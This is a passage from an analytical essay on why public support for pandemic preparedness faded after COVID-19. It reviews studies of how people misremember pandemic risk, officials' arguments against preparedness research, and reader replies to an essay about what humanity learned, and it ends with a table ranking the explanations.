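Judgments of the government divided in the same way. People who cared little about their vaccination status gave its measures middling ratings, whether or not they were vaccinated. Among people who identified more strongly with their status, the vaccinated were more approving and the unvaccinated more hostile. People who remembered more fear and trust than they had reported earlier also tended to rate the measures more favorably, though the correlation was modest (0.24).

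In the second study, Sprengholz and colleagues tried to correct these memories. In January 2023, they went back to 3,105 Germans and Austrians and asked about December 2021. People in one group could improve their chances in a €100 lottery by remembering accurately, and those in another learned how often other people misremembered. Neither treatment made a detectable difference, although the results were too imprecise to rule out a small one. The information treatment was also a weak test because participants received a randomly chosen figure between 10% and 90%. Some learned that only 10% of other people had underestimated their past answers, which gave them little reason to doubt their own memories.

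A bigger reward made people's recall a little more accurate. In July 2023, 906 vaccinated Germans were asked to recall their answers from 2021, and half were offered a chance to win €25 each for accuracy. Those not offered the reward remembered rating their chance of infection 1.6 points higher than they had, on a seven-point scale. The reward reduced this error by 0.38 points, or about a quarter. People also overestimated how severe they had expected the illness to be, how much they had avoided contacts and how much they had trusted the government, but by much less.

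Sprengholz and colleagues conclude that motives distort these memories, because people recalled more accurately when they had a reason to. As a check, they also asked participants what time of day they had taken the first survey, which nobody has a reason to distort, and the reward did not significantly improve those answers. This check is less convincing than it looks, because the reward increased the influence of the true answer by similar amounts, 0.09 for the time of day and 0.08 for the pandemic questions combined. Only the second increase was statistically significant, but it drew on six questions instead of one. People who identified strongly as vaccinated and those who identified strongly as unvaccinated made opposite errors, which is better evidence of motive. Even so, part of the vaccinated group's error could have another cause, since catching the virus really had become more likely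 by 2022 and people may have assumed the earlier risk was similar.

In the fourth study, 5,121 people in ten countries guessed in spring 2023 how their compatriots had answered a survey in March and April 2020. In every country, most people overestimated how many had thought they would probably be infected. In all but Japan and Mexico, most people underestimated how many had thought the illness could be serious, and in Britain 97% did. Guesses about other people are only a rough substitute for personal memories.

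Participants also gave their views on the future:

- The share who said they would comply with rules in a similar pandemic ranged from 49% in Japan to 84% in Mexico. It was 64% in the United States, as Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from the past*, report.
- People who judged the past measures harshly were less willing to comply in every country except Japan, with correlations from 0.18 in Mexico to 0.56 in Germany.
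- Between 19% (Sweden) and 49% (Mexico) wanted to see politicians punished for their handling of the pandemic, and between 12% (Sweden) and 27% (Italy) wanted scientists punished.

Mexico had both the most people who wanted to punish politicians and the most who would comply in a future pandemic, so anger about the last response does not always mean that people will defy the next one.

None of the four studies included questions about paying for preparedness. The vaccinated majority remembered being more worried than they had been, which should increase support for preparing, if it has any effect. Distorted memory is therefore a poor explanation for low spending. It better explains why people struggle to agree on what went wrong, because those who argue about the 2020 restrictions remember different levels of danger.

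### People who learned to distrust preparedness

A reader named Larks replied to Rendall that many people thought health authorities had abused the great power they received during COVID-19 and did not want to give them more. For people who reason this way, the pandemic did change their views, but it gave them a reason to oppose spending. The view is common among Republicans, most of whom told the Pew Research Center that their area should have had fewer restrictions.

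People with this view have run American health agencies since 2025. *As COVID ‘contrarians’ take power, experts warn we’re even less prepared* (Allen, 2025) described this change as it was beginning. The fullest statement of their case is a November 2025 City Journal essay by Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and his deputy, Matthew Memoli. They argue that the "pandemic preparedness playbook" of the past two decades failed catastrophically and may itself have caused COVID-19.

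The playbook, as Bhattacharya and Memoli describe it, is a plan in which scientists collect unknown viruses from wildlife in remote places, test in laboratories which of them could infect people, and develop vaccines and drugs in advance against the most threatening ones. They object that collecting or handling the viruses could start an outbreak, that the virus which eventually spreads will differ from those collected, and that nobody can test the vaccines and drugs on people before an outbreak. They add that the system rewards scientists and companies for exaggerating threats. They accept that another pandemic will come, but would spend the money on known diseases and on improving people's general health. Infection Control Today reports that Bhattacharya and a colleague have since described removing biodefence and pandemic preparedness from the main priorities of a strategic plan.

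The argument depends heavily on where the virus came from. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the research in question caused COVID-19. A tenth of Cutler and Summers's $16 trillion, spread over 20 years, is $80 billion a year for the United States alone. That is more than twice the $32 billion a year that a programme would be worth if it cut expected pandemic losses by a tenth. This calculation overstates the cost of the research, because it uses a 20-year period known to contain a catastrophe, and Osterholm thinks the origin will never be settled conclusively. Still, someone could think this research costs more than it is worth without being confident that the virus leaked from a laboratory.

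But the conclusion applies only to collecting and modifying dangerous viruses, not to masks, wastewater monitoring, ventilation or spare vaccine factories. The development of COVID-19 vaccines also seems to contradict the claim that advance work on vaccines is unlikely to help. Before 2020, scientists at the NIH and elsewhere had worked out how to stabilise the spike protein of the MERS virus, and several of the first COVID-19 vaccines used the same method. General good health is valuable, but healthy young adults still died in the 1918 influenza pandemic.

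Bhattacharya and Memoli also fear that stockpiles give a false sense of security and empower people who want lockdowns. South Korea's experience suggests the opposite, because the testing and tracing it prepared after MERS helped it avoid a national lockdown. People who hated the restrictions of 2020 have good reason to want preparation that makes such restrictions unnecessary.

Faust and Rasmussen (2025), a doctor and a virologist, called the essay a "head-in-the-sand approach" and noted that Bhattacharya had co-written the Great Barrington Declaration, which argued against lockdowns in October 2020. Bhattacharya therefore formed part of the view before most of the evidence existed, which bears on whether he learned it from that evidence. Even so, the officials who made these decisions have given this reason themselves, and there is no comparable evidence for boredom or the lack of a villain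 as explanations.

### Whether "humanity" learned anything

*Humanity Learned Almost Nothing From COVID-19*, a blog essay posted almost six years after the pandemic began, argues that governments spent trillions while the danger was pressing, made large promises, and then forgot them when modest sums would have done the most good. Its main evidence is that funding fell short of plans. By its count, HERA had received about €3.3 billion of a promised €4.5 billion, and the $88.2 billion White House plan had led to about $770 million. The essay grants that scientists gained technical knowledge, such as how to make mRNA vaccines, but suggests that many other people came to believe that pandemics are not real or that vaccines do not work.

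One objection from readers was that the essay treats a lack of funding as a lack of learning. Many useful reforms cost almost nothing, such as making it easier to run human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Governments can also spend heavily on a problem without doing any good. This is a fair criticism of judging learning by budgets alone, but many governments made neither the cheap changes nor the expensive ones.

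Another reader noted that, of the essay's three main examples, the Pandemic Fund had received what donors pledged, HERA had received about three quarters of its money with two years to go, and Congress had never approved the White House plan. On these figures, nobody created large programmes and then abandoned them. The reader wondered whether people had forgotten about preparedness or had never cared much about it, even in 2020. A surge of support that faded would need a different explanation from one that never happened.

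A third objection was that there is no single "Humanity" that could learn. Some people and organisations act purposefully and sometimes succeed, like VaccinateCA, a volunteer project that helped Californians find vaccine doses, but nobody is in charge of humanity as a whole. The record supports this, as countries have responded so differently that an average would not describe any of them. Taiwan kept its masks usable for 17 years after SARS, while Canada let its stock expire. Since COVID-19, Australia has opened a disease control agency, while the United States has cut its own.

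Other readers disputed the lesson itself. One thought the response was severely overdone and sacrificed the young for the old. Another argued that if research meant to prepare for pandemics may have caused this one, more money for preparedness is not the obvious conclusion. A third doubted that all the plans announced in a hurry in 2021 and 2022 deserved funding. The essay also originally put the loss of world output at $82 trillion over five years, which was the worst of four scenarios from May 2020. The corrected figure is $17–35 trillion.

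The essay concludes that plans for AI safety should not count on people reacting sensibly to a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to alarm everyone but not to destroy them. Soares had drawn the same inference from COVID-19 in 2022. His critics pointed to cases in which governments did act, such as the 11 September attacks, the Y2K computer bug and the Nunn-Lugar programme, which secured Soviet weapons after the Cold War. One failure shows that a warning can go unheeded, but it is little evidence of how often that happens.

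### Ranking the explanations

The table orders the explanations by the strength of the evidence that each one affected preparedness.

| Explanation | Fits the refusals of 2021–22 | Fits the American cuts since 2025 | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit for prevention | Yes | Partly | Election results and disaster spending |
| The response did more harm than the disease | Hardly | Yes | Officials' own stated reasons |
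| Party division | Poorly | Yes | Repeated polls |
| Spending fatigue | Yes | Poorly | Second-hand accounts |
| Reformers started late | Partly | No | Timing of proposals, which is mixed |
| Survivors felt reassured | Possibly | Possibly | Experiments on storms and one poll |
| No villain | Possibly | Poorly | The anthrax letters, a single case |
| Dull remedies | Possibly | Possibly | None |
| Emotional avoidance | Possibly | Poorly | None |

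The lack of credit for preparedness comes first because it is the only explanation backed by measurements of voters' behavior, and because it applies to both Europe and the United States. But since it applies everywhere, it cannot explain why some governments prepare anyway. The belief that the response did more harm than the disease is better documented as an explanation for the recent American cuts, but it explains little before 2025. It also overlaps so much with party division that it is barely possible to separate the two in polls.

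Nobody has properly tested the bottom three explanations or Manheim's. Boredom and the missing villain would be easy to study. Researchers could describe the same programme to one group as a race to make a vaccine in 100 days and to another as better ventilation, then ask how much public money each group would spend. They could do the same with an outbreak, attributing it either to a laboratory's carelessness or to natural spread from a bat. To test avoidance, they would need to measure behaviour, such as whether people skip an article about the next pandemic when they could read something else. To test Manheim's explanation, they would need to compare countries by when somebody had a finished proposal, and see whether those that had one by the end of 2020 got more of what they asked for.
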